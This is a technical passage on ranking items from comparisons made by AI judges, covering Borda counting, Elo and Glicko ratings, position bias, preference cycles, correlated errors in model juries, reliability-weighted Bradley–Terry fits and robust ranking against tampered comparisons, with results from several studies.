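A developer can also score each item by its position in each group and add up the scores. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends Shah and Wainwright's theorem on win counts to groups of m items. First place in a group scores 1, and each lower place scores no more than the place above it, down to a minimum of zero. If the scores fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, an item's score in a group is the fraction of the other items it beats, so the totals give the same order as counting wins over all the pairs in the groups.

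Let Δₖ be the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest average scores over all possible groups, and let N be the expected number of ranked groups that include each item. In each round, the judge ranks each possible group with probability p. If p is at most 1/2, one of the theorem's bounds can be rearranged to

P(wrong top k) ≤ k(n − k) × e^(−NΔₖ² / (4 − 2p))

The result doesn't assume the Plackett–Luce model or any other model of the judge. If the Plackett–Luce model holds, the average scores rank the items by strength under any such scoring rule that gives first place a higher score than last place.

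Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance of finding the best of 100 items when it leads the next by 0.1. If p is close to zero, as when the judge ranks only a small fraction of the possible groups, each item must appear about 3,000 times. This number doesn't depend on group size as long as the gap stays the same. With equal steps, the gap does stay the same if preferences between two items don't depend on the others shown. That takes about 150,000 ordinary comparisons or 30,000 rankings of ten. In this bound, being ranked against nine opponents counts the same for an item as being compared with one. The bound covers the worst case, so the real saving is probably larger than fivefold.

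Chen and colleagues also sharpen the original result for pairs. When the judge compares every pair equally often, their bound reduces the repeats per pair in the earlier example from 30 to eight. They also prove a limit for every other method, but the gap between the two bounds generally widens as groups get larger, so better methods than counting may exist for large groups.

In simulations with ten items in groups of four, scores in equal steps produced fewer errors than the alternatives tested. Counting was competitive with Spectral MLE when the judge ranked most of the possible groups, but less so when it ranked few of them and some groups had many more rankings than others. Counting also did best on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, but that test favoured it because the researchers used a count over the full data to define the correct order.

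Jordan Louviere developed best–worst scaling, an older use of the same idea, for human surveys in the late 1980s. Respondents see a few items, often four or five, and name only the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices give the order of five of the six pairs. A simple score is the number of times an item was named best minus the number of times it was named worst. For groups of four, this gives the same order as scoring the positions 1, ½, ½ and 0, so the theorem applies to it. A batch fit to the five pairs would not be consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, because it would compare second place with last place but not with third.

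If only adjacent pairs in a ranking are counted, wins minus losses can't distinguish the items between first and last. In a group of ten, the first item scores 1, the last scores −1 and the other eight score 0, which is exactly the best–worst score.

### Choosing the K-factor

A rating kept across rounds must move quickly enough to reach the right level for an item, but not so quickly that a few lucky results change the ranking. The table gives rough calculations for an item whose rating starts moderately too high or too low, and whose opponents are as strong as it is and have accurate ratings. The last column is the standard deviation of the item's rating once it has settled around the right level.

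| K-factor | Error removed after 20 comparisons | Error removed after 100 comparisons | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 44% | 19 points |
| 8 | 21% | 69% | 26 points |
| 16 | 37% | 90% | 37 points |
| 32 | 61% | 99% | 53 points |
| 64 | 86% | Nearly 100% | 76 points |

With 20 comparisons per item, as in Afonso's design, a K of 32 removes most of the starting error, while a K of 4 leaves nearly all of it. With hundreds of comparisons, a K of 32 adds needless random variation. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, give 4 to 32 as the typical range for K and suggest treating items less than 50 points apart as practically tied. At a K of 32, a single rating randomly varies by about 50 points.

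A fixed K adjusts every item's rating at the same rate, although a new item needs larger steps than one with a long record. The Glicko system, which Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, gives each item a rating deviation that measures how uncertain its rating is. If a new item with a deviation of 300 beats an equally rated opponent with a deviation of 50, it gains about 148 points under Glicko's formulas. If its own deviation were also 50, it would gain only about 7. An item's deviation shrinks as results accumulate, so its steps get smaller. A win also raises the winner's rating less when the opponent's rating is uncertain.

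### Shuffling the order of comparisons

Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, shuffled the results into up to 10,000 orders, and recalculated the ratings for each. The ratings were stable when one model won about 60% of the time or more, but when the models were closely matched, a single order often put the weaker one ahead, especially with a large K. Ratings based on human votes between two Dolly models, one of which won 51% of the time, were similarly unstable.

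This happens because the rating steps are large compared with the gap they are meant to measure. A model that wins 55% of the time against another should lead it by 35 points. With K at 32, the gap between their ratings has a standard deviation of about 76 points over a long run of results, so by a rough calculation the better model finishes behind about one time in three.

Boubdir and colleagues advised averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders of the comparisons. This removes most of the effect of order but doesn't add any judgements. A model with a true win rate of 51% will lose more than half of 1,000 comparisons about one time in four, and averaging over more orders won't then put it ahead.

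Averaging also can't make up for a K that is too small. In one test, model A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, the ratings averaged over 100 orders wrongly put C above B, at 1361 to 1343. C could lose points only through its comparisons with B, and the small steps left its rating too high. With K at 16, B finished ahead of C, at 1341 to 1333.

### Four rating methods on the same votes

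In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared Elo, a Bradley–Terry batch fit, Glicko and a random-walk method on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with about the same number for each.

The researchers looked for triples of models in which the first beat the second by majority and the second beat the third, and checked whether each method ranked the three in that order. They also measured how well ratings computed from three quarters of the votes predicted the number of wins in the remaining quarter.

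| Method | Triples in order, Arena | Triples in order, SLAM | Prediction F1, Arena | Prediction F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch fit | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random walk | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the methods predicted almost equally well, and their rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with a ranking by win rate. They differed more on the uneven Arena data, where Elo predicted best and the batch fit preserved the most triples. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven data and a batch fit in other cases. They argue that a batch fit can rank a new model too high if the model has won most of its few comparisons. But the version they tested had no settings to tune, and many developers add a penalty for extreme strengths to limit this problem.

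They advise against Elo because its results changed so much with K. The best K was below the usual 32. On the SLAM data, two runs that each averaged over 10,000 orders still disagreed about which of two models ranked higher. That disagreement probably matters little. In the simulations by Boubdir and colleagues, averages over 100 orders had standard errors of about 3 points with K at 16. If the variation is similar here, 10,000 orders would reduce that to about 0.3 points, so only models that are nearly tied could change places.

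A batch fit needs neither a K-factor nor shuffling, which is why many evaluations of finished answers or fixed model versions now use one.

### New items, changing items and changing judges

Persistent ratings can drift even when no item changes. Suppose a developer removes a weak item after its rating has fallen from 1000 to 900 and replaces it with a new one at 1000. The 100 points that the old item lost stay with the items that beat it. If this happens repeatedly, the surviving items' ratings rise although the items are no better than before. When strong new items enter at 1000, they take points from older ones whose quality hasn't changed. Comparing ratings from different rounds can therefore mislead. Keeping a few items in the pool with fixed ratings gives the scale a reference point.

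Changing the judge causes a different problem, because the old ratings reflect the previous judge's preferences. With K at 32, the effect of an old result on a rating halves after about 15 further comparisons between close opponents, so the ratings gradually shift towards the new judge's preferences. In the meantime, the ranking mixes the two. A batch fit to the whole record would mix them permanently, but a developer who has stored the judgements can refit using only those from the new judge.

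The same fading helps when the items themselves change, as when a developer keeps updating a model under the same name.

### Using ratings to choose the next group

Persistent ratings are also useful for choosing what to compare next. In the simulations in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, matching texts with similar ratings consistently gave better results than matching them at random. The simulations used Elo to choose the matches, but a batch fit to the same comparisons gave more accurate final ratings than Elo did. A developer can therefore use quick, approximate ratings during collection and replace them with a batch fit at the end. Win counts would be a poor replacement, as they are under Swiss pairing.

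If each group contains items with similar ratings, an item that starts with unlucky results will then meet mostly weak opponents and may need many rounds to recover. Including some random groups lets it meet stronger items sooner and adds comparisons between items far apart in the ranking.

A persistent rating is still the better choice when a developer must act on each result as it arrives, when items change over time, or when storing every judgement is impractical. Training a model can involve both immediate decisions and changing items, since the model improves while the system is choosing its opponents. Even then, a developer who has kept the recent judgements can periodically refit the ratings to them to correct drift.

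## How AI judges err and what repeated votes and juries correct

If a judge picks the better of two items 60% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of three votes is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68% and a majority of 11 75%. This follows a general pattern described by the jury theorem, which goes back to a 1785 work by the Marquis de Condorcet. When each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The theorem applies to a jury of different judges and to one judge that answers repeatedly.

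The judge must be right more often than wrong on each pair, and a good average does not guarantee this. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on 80% of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, because something in those pairs misleads it. A single vote is right 64% of the time overall.

| Votes per pair | Accuracy if the judge is right 60% of the time on every pair | Accuracy if 20% of the pairs mislead the judge |
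|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 65% | 70% |
| 5 | 68% | 73% |
| 11 | 75% | 79% |
| 31 | 87% | 82% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

When some pairs mislead the judge, adding votes raises accuracy to a peak of about 82% and then lowers it towards 80%. With a few votes, the majority still gets some of the misleading pairs right by luck, but as votes are added it gets nearly all of them wrong.

Ratings and win counts can sometimes overcome an error of this kind, because they also use each item's results against the rest of the pool. Suppose a judge compares every pair of 20 answers once per round. A beats each of the 18 other answers 80% of the time and B beats each of them 70% of the time, but the judge always prefers B to A because it misreads one sentence when it sees them together. A then wins 14.4 comparisons per round on average, and B wins 13.6. With enough rounds, a win count or a batch fit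 puts A first, while a majority vote on A and B stays wrong. This only works if the pool is large enough, since with ten answers B would lead by 6.6 wins to 6.4.

If the judge instead favours B for its length, B's win rate rises across the whole pool, so ratings can't correct the error either.

### Asking the same judge again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an AI judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most frequent verdict. At that rate, about 14 outcomes in a 100-question benchmark would differ from the judge's most frequent verdict with one vote per question, and about five with 11 votes.

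"Incorrect" here means different from the same judge's majority over 50 trials. The study has no correct answers, so it measures how repeatable the verdicts are, not how accurate they are.

The improvement is also much smaller than the jury theorem would predict from the average rate of minority verdicts. If 13.6% of verdicts on every question were in the minority, three votes would match the majority 95% of the time and 11 votes more than 99% of the time. In the study, three votes reached 90% and 11 reached 95%, because the variation was concentrated in some of the questions. On 14 of the 29 questions, 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. Those 15 needed 15 votes to reach 90%. Even the majority of 50 votes is an uncertain standard for the closest pairs. If a judge prefers one answer 52% of the time, most of the 50 votes will favour the other answer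 about one time in three.

Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, so verdicts on more varied answers should be more consistent. A developer can save votes by asking the judge a few times about every pair, then asking again only about pairs where its verdicts differ. This improves the estimate of the judge's preference on close pairs, but adds no votes on pairs where the judge is consistently wrong.

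Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word at each step, reduced the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. Repeating one prompt can't average out the effect of its wording, so a developer who plans to collect ten votes may do better to spread them over several wordings.

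### Re-running a leaderboard

A judge can change its verdict on some comparisons from one run to the next and still produce a stable ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) re-ran the judging for three leaderboards ten times, with the temperature at zero and the ten competing models' answers unchanged. On two of them, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed on about 5% of these comparisons. Yet the same model came first in every run, and the top three and top five contained the same models, because each model's win rate was an average over at least 500 prompts.

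Among the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5%. Sonnet's top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

On these figures, re-running such a judge seems a poor use of money. If verdicts are simply wins or losses, a 5% chance that two runs disagree adds 0.025 to the variance of each verdict. The total variance is 0.25 for a model that wins half its comparisons, so repeating every comparison could remove at most a tenth of the variance in the win rate and shrink its margin of error by about 5%. Doubling the number of prompts would shrink the margin by 29%. Ayyagari's analysis of Arena-Hard supports this conclusion. Six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to establish, and a perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved.

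Changing the judge affected the results more than re-running the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, based mostly on how vendors and public leaderboards rank the models. Twelve held in all ten runs of the main judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Ten consistent runs of one judge can therefore give a result that another judge reverses. A failure doesn't show that a judge was wrong, because the expected results are not known to be true.

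Two of the 15 failed because every judge that tested them preferred the other model. In one case, all three judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari looked only at prompts where both models' answers were close in length to the reference answer, two of the three judges preferred Claude, so the unanimous verdict may have come from a shared preference for longer answers.

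### The order of the two answers

A judge's preference for the first or second position can be a random or a shared error, depending on how the developer orders the answers. Suppose a judge would pick the better of two answers 60% of the time if order had no effect, but being first doubles an answer's odds of being picked. The judge then picks the better answer 75% of the time when it comes first and 43% of the time when it comes second. If the better answer always comes second, extra votes make the wrong result more likely. If half the votes use each order, the judge is right 59% of the time on average, and extra votes help.

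The effect is still common in recent models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers in both orders. Depending on the judge, the two verdicts matched for 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. They recorded the remaining pairs as ties. This keeps an answer from winning because of its position, but it doesn't reveal which answer is better.

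Position bias is easy to confuse with a preference for one of the answers. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, labelled A, on 21 of 29 questions. But all the A answers came from GPT-4o-mini and all the B answers from GPT-4o. Yagubyan also describes the order as random in each trial. If so, a preference for the first position would mostly have made the verdicts switch between the two answers. The result could instead reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers. Reporting the verdicts separately for each order would distinguish the two explanations.

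Ayyagari's main experiment always showed the reference answer first, so a position preference would not have averaged out. A pilot test on 80 prompts swapped the order, and the same model won overall in every run. However, the two models in that test differed clearly in quality, and position matters most when the answers are similarly good.

### Preference cycles

Random error produces cycles at a predictable rate. If a judge gets each pair wrong with the same probability e, independently, three items form a cycle with probability

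e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The first term is the chance that the judge reverses only the comparison between the best and the worst item, and the second is the chance that it reverses only the other two comparisons. A judge with a 5% error rate produces cycles in 4.75% of cases, and one that guesses at random produces them in 25%.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval by comparing three models' answers to the same request in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared in 4% of requests when the three models differed clearly in quality and in 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles appeared in 21% to 23% of requests, however close the models were in quality. By the formula, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have to make independent errors in about 30% to 35% of its comparisons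 to produce that many cycles.

Position bias explains part of this. Swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts for more than 96% of requests. Averaging the two orders instead of picking one at random reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, because its two verdicts often cancelled out, leaving an average close to 50% that could fall on either side by chance.

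GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles in which none of the three verdicts changed when the order of each pair was reversed. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that it applied different criteria to different pairs. If so, more votes would only confirm the cycle. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly.

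When the researchers pooled the verdicts on many requests, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the choice of opponent still affected the ranking. They ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, trying each of the 20 in that role, and only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths avoids this dependence on one opponent, and it raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.63 to 0.68. Correcting for answer length raised the correlation further, to 0.86, so in this test a known shared error reduced agreement with human votes more than the choice of schedule and scoring method did.

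Other studies report a wide range of cycle rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Cycles can also be spread unevenly across documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges produced cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three, but 33% to 50% of the source documents had at least one. For the worst document, one judge's verdicts formed cycles in 30% of the sets, more than guessing would give on average. A developer could send such documents to human reviewers.

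Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend measuring cycles and run-to-run stability separately. When a judge compares every pair of n items once, the win counts are enough to calculate the number of cycles:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

where wᵢ is the number of wins for item i. The first term counts all the sets of three. The second counts the sets without a cycle, since each of those has exactly one item that beats the other two. If five answers win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, nine of the ten sets have no cycle and one does. Dividing by the largest possible number of cycles, which is five here, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a consistency score of 0.8.

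A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A program that drew a new random order on each run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unstable. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritise people for homelessness services and emergency care, a Llama model always had the fewest cycles, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings. They point out that neither measure can detect a judge that is consistently biased.

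### Juries of different models

A jury may do worse than its best member even when its members err independently. If three such judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker judges outvote the best one too often. Juries work best when their members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better answer in each pair is known. The majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. If each judge had kept its own error rate but the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 99.5% of the time.

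Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their combined vote varies as much as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation on RewardBench was 0.44, so the nine judges counted as two. At that correlation, a jury of any size would count as fewer than 2.3. This number describes how much the vote share varies and doesn't convert directly into accuracy, but it does show why adding similar judges soon stops helping.

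Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In Kohli's tests of language inference, where judges label how two statements relate, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. On one set of these questions, when all nine judges chose the same label, it differed from the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, their unanimous label would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

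Models of different designs can also err alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All four graded single items against written criteria. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. A jury that took the median verdict never did significantly better than its most accurate member. Most of the judges also graded more harshly than people did on most of the graded scales. This harshness would largely cancel out in a pairwise comparison because it lowers both items' grades, so these results may overstate how often the same models would err together on pairs.

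Han and Kim tested the ranking that a jury produces. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods and used human votes from Chatbot Arena on nine systems. Five judges compared the same 4,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted one ranking to each judge's verdicts and another to the jury's majority votes. The last column of the table comes from about 500 pairs that each judge assessed three times.

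| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes | Pairs of systems in the opposite order, out of 36 | Same verdict all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 | 100% |
| Majority of the five | 0.778 | 4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 | 80.7% |

The jury did worse than two of its members and better than the other three. It trailed the best judges by only two pairs of systems, so a different set of systems could easily have changed the result. After seeing three judges' results, the researchers also changed how the majority vote treats ties. Human votes show which answers people prefer, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that a judge is inaccurate. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have lowered its score.

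Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker judges agree with people. On the 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference on all but one with 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with as many as 100 verdicts. This was partly because judges favoured particular developers' systems. Luna scored Anthropic's systems much higher than human voters did, and Flash-Lite favoured those of its own developer, Google.

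Three of the judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna, all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. But each comparison has only one human vote, and if that voter made an odd choice, good judges would all disagree with it. When Han and Kim pooled the votes for each pair of systems, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs, which suggests that much of the shared disagreement came from odd human votes.

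In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had a jury of 11 models label texts, for example by news topic or by whether a film review was positive. The jury's majority label often matched or beat the best single model. The models were choosing among clearly defined categories, so the result may not carry over to comparisons of two good answers.

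Comparing a jury with its best member also sets a high standard, because a developer can't tell which judge is best without correct answers or human votes. In Han and Kim's study, a developer who picked one of the five judges at random would have got a rank correlation of 0.66 on average, and might have picked Luna. The jury got 0.778, so a jury offers some protection against a bad choice. Developers can also weight the judges by estimated reliability, but this gained little in Kohli's tests when errors were strongly correlated.

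Two judges can agree and both be wrong. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs of systems and were both wrong on the same one, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed the error. Keeping only the conclusions that Haiku and Luna shared would have settled just eight pairs, seven of them correctly. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels for the task. A developer can use these labels to decide which judges to trust before paying for thousands more verdicts.

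## Models that estimate the judge's reliability along with the ranking

An unweighted jury can do worse than its best member, but a developer without correct answers doesn't know which member that is. Some ranking models estimate each judge's reliability and each item's strength together from the judgements themselves, and give reliable judges more weight. They measure reliability by how well a judge's verdicts fit the common ranking. This helps when judges err independently, but it can make a ranking worse when most of them share a bias.

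### One extra number for each judge

These models give each judge k a discrimination parameter, γₖ, which multiplies the difference in strength between two items. If sᵢ is the log strength of item i, then

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If two items' log strengths differ by 1, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers the stronger item 88% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 1 does so 73% of the time. A judge with a γ of 0 chooses at random. A judge with a γ of −1 prefers the stronger item 27% of the time, so its verdicts are informative if the developer reverses them.

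A computer fits the model without correct answers by looking for the strengths and γ values that together make the recorded judgements most probable. In an ordinary batch fit, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. Here the two totals are equal after each judgement is multiplied by its judge's γ, so a judge with a γ near zero hardly affects the ranking. Each γ also depends on the ranking. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two judges compare the same pairs, the one with the higher γ makes choices that agree better with the fitted strengths.

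The model lets judges differ in how sharply they separate items, but not in how they order them, except by reversing the whole order. Suppose three judges prefer X to Y at odds of 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1. The logarithms of these odds are in the ratio 2:1:0, so the judges' γ values must be in that ratio too, and so must their log odds for every other pair. Two judges would break this rule if one valued accuracy and the other style.

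The judgements don't determine the scale or the sign of γ. Doubling every log strength and halving every γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does reversing both the ranking and the sign of every γ. Xu and colleagues require every γ to be positive and the logarithms of the γ values to add up to zero. Liu, Li and colleagues allow negative values but require all the γ values to add up to 1, on the assumption that most judges are responsible. When they dropped this rule and started the fit from five random points, two runs produced one order and three produced the opposite order.

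The second rule can fail even when most judges are responsible. If six weak judges have values of 0.1 and four reversed judges have values of −0.5, the total is negative and the rule reverses the ranking. Requiring positive values makes it impossible to represent a reversed judge, so the fit pushes that judge's γ towards zero, which effectively discards its verdicts. Zero has no logarithm, and Xu and colleagues had to leave out one judge whose γ was close to zero because the calculation became unstable.

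Methods that weight all judges equally, such as a win count or an ordinary batch fit, will find the right order with enough judgements if every γ is positive and every judge sees every pair equally often. Under these conditions, the pooled judgements satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Xu and colleagues assume this equal schedule in their proofs, so the lasting error they describe in unweighted fits affects the distances between items. Weighting judges by reliability can still improve the order when judgements are few, or when good and bad judges have compared different pairs.

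### Gains over equal weights

Xu and colleagues had ten AI judges compare answers from 20 models on Chatbot Arena and checked the results against a ranking fitted to human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 when the judges had equal weights and 0.996 when their weights were estimated. Three swaps between neighbouring models would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.996. They note that the estimated weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first, in line with its reputation at the time. But its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each model's score had a margin of error of about 0.21.

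The researchers also count narrower margins of error as a benefit of the weights. On the Chatbot Arena data, the margins were 5% narrower on average, but the range of scores was about a third smaller, so the margins were wider relative to the gaps between models. In another test, with 45 models and 18 judges, the weighted fit needed fewer judgements to approach its final result. The researchers compared each fit with its own result on the full data, so this test shows that the weighted fit settled faster, not that it was more accurate.

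Liu, Li and colleagues used human voters, not AI judges. Their data set had 4,321 votes on 20 models from 42 people who had each voted at least 50 times. The weights reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.1234 to 0.1208, a difference about as large as the variation they report for each figure. Replacing Elo updates with an ordinary batch fit made almost no difference to the predictions.

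*Who can we trust?* applies the idea to a jury of eight small open-weight models. Its method, BT-σ, divides the strength difference by a number for each judge instead of multiplying by one. It also uses the probability that the judge gives to each answer instead of only the verdict. For each of 100 news articles, the judges compared every pair of 16 summaries in both orders. They did the same with six replies in each of 60 conversations. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four qualities, such as coherence and fluency.

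| Method | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Batch fit to averaged probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Batch fit after adjusting each judge's confidence to human scores | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Correcting for position probably explains the difference between the first two rows. According to the printed formulas, the batch fit used probabilities averaged over both orders of presentation, while the win rates used only one order for each item. The paper instead attributes the difference to the Bradley–Terry model, which imposes one consistent ranking. But every pair met equally often, and on such a schedule a batch fit ranks items in the same order as their win rates.

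Weighting the judges added 0.011 for summaries and 0.013 for replies, the difference between the second and fourth rows. It improved the results on six of the eight qualities. BT-σ also did slightly better than the method in the third row, although that method set its adjustments using the same human scores it was tested on. On summaries, a batch fit to the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The weighted jury only matched this result, but it didn't need human data to identify the best judge.

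The estimated weights followed the judges' consistency more closely than their accuracy. Across the eight judges, a judge's weight had a correlation of 0.72 on summaries and 0.67 on replies with its agreement with human scores, and of 0.90 and 0.93 with its freedom from preference cycles. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would have no cycles. A judge can also gain weight by being overconfident, because the model is fitted to the probabilities the judge reports. If one judge reports 95% where another reports 70%, and they choose the same winners, the first will appear better at telling the answers apart.

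### Calibrating a judge with human votes

Kargi and Salinas used human votes, instead of agreement between judges, to decide how much confidence to place in a verdict. Each judge scored both answers on six criteria from 1 to 10, in both orders of presentation. If d is the difference between the two average scores, the chance that people prefer the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

β acts like a discrimination parameter, but it comes from votes in which people chose a winner. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 across the eight judges. With a β of 0.5, people have a 62% chance of choosing the option the judge scored one point higher, and an 88% chance if the lead is four points. In the data, judges agreed with the human choice 53% of the time when the scores were very close and 85% when they were more than four points apart.

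Treating every verdict as certain had stretched the rating scale, so strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low. Using the calibrated probabilities in a batch fit reduced the average error against human ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points on held-out models, whose human votes were not used to set β. As with the juries, the order of the models hardly changed.

The method can rate a new model without human votes on it, but needs human votes on other models to set β. In a test with three judges, votes among five models worked nearly as well as votes among 44, with an average error of 19.2 points compared with 17.8.

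A margin of error requires more human data. Kargi and Salinas used conformal prediction, which bases the margin for a new case on the errors in earlier ones. For each of 27 models with known human ratings, they divided the error in the judge-based rating by that rating's estimated sampling error. They used the 26th smallest ratio to set the width of the interval for a new model. If the new model resembles the earlier ones, the interval should contain its human rating at least 90% of the time. Depending on the judge, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide before calibration and 74 to 143 points wide after it.

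The intervals were less reliable on other collections of votes. When the researchers reused the old error ratios, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time on a newer set of models and 82% on a French-language site. Recalculating the ratios from human ratings on the new data raised both figures to about 94%. Two Qwen judges also did badly in French, where their score differences hardly predicted human choices. Calibration reduced their rank correlations with human ratings from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58. One of them changed its choice in 47% of comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed, a warning sign that developers can check for without human votes.

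### Deliberately corrupted comparisons

Reliability weights work well against a minority of judges whose answers are random or reversed. In separate tests, Liu, Li and colleagues altered the votes of up to half of their voters by reversing votes, replacing them with ties, randomly changing each win to a tie or a loss, or mixing these changes. They then compared each method's ranking with its ranking before the changes. Using only ties hardly affected any method. In the other tests, the weighted fit had about 30% as many inconsistencies as the unweighted methods. Nearly all the altered voters received negative values, and the researchers identified them with an F1 score of at least about 0.9.

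This approach depends on knowing who made each judgement. Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, consider a case in which someone has tampered with certain pairs. Their method builds a table of the log odds for every pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, each entry is the difference between two log strengths, so the strengths of the n items determine the whole table, and a few altered entries will conflict with the rest. The method uses robust principal component analysis to separate the table into a regular pattern and a small number of exceptions, then ranks the items from the regular pattern.

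The method can recover the order only if the tampering affects few of each item's pairs and the true preferences follow a simple pattern, such as the Bradley–Terry model. It also needs enough repeated judgements to estimate each pair's odds accurately. If someone reverses every pair, the altered table fits the pattern as well as the original did, so no method can detect the change from the table alone.

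The theorem as printed gives little practical assurance. For 15 items, it requires more than 600 billion repeats per pair, even in the most favourable case. Its limit on altered pairs per item is also below one under the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not cover any tampering. An extra factor of √n in the formula may be a mistake, but even without it, the limit would reach one altered pair per item only with at least several hundred items.

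Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on 15 responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. They used GPT-4 Turbo's ranking to build a table of preferences, then removed about 10% of the entries and altered about 10%. The method recovered the original order. However, the test started from exact probabilities, so it did not show how the method handles tampering and random error together.

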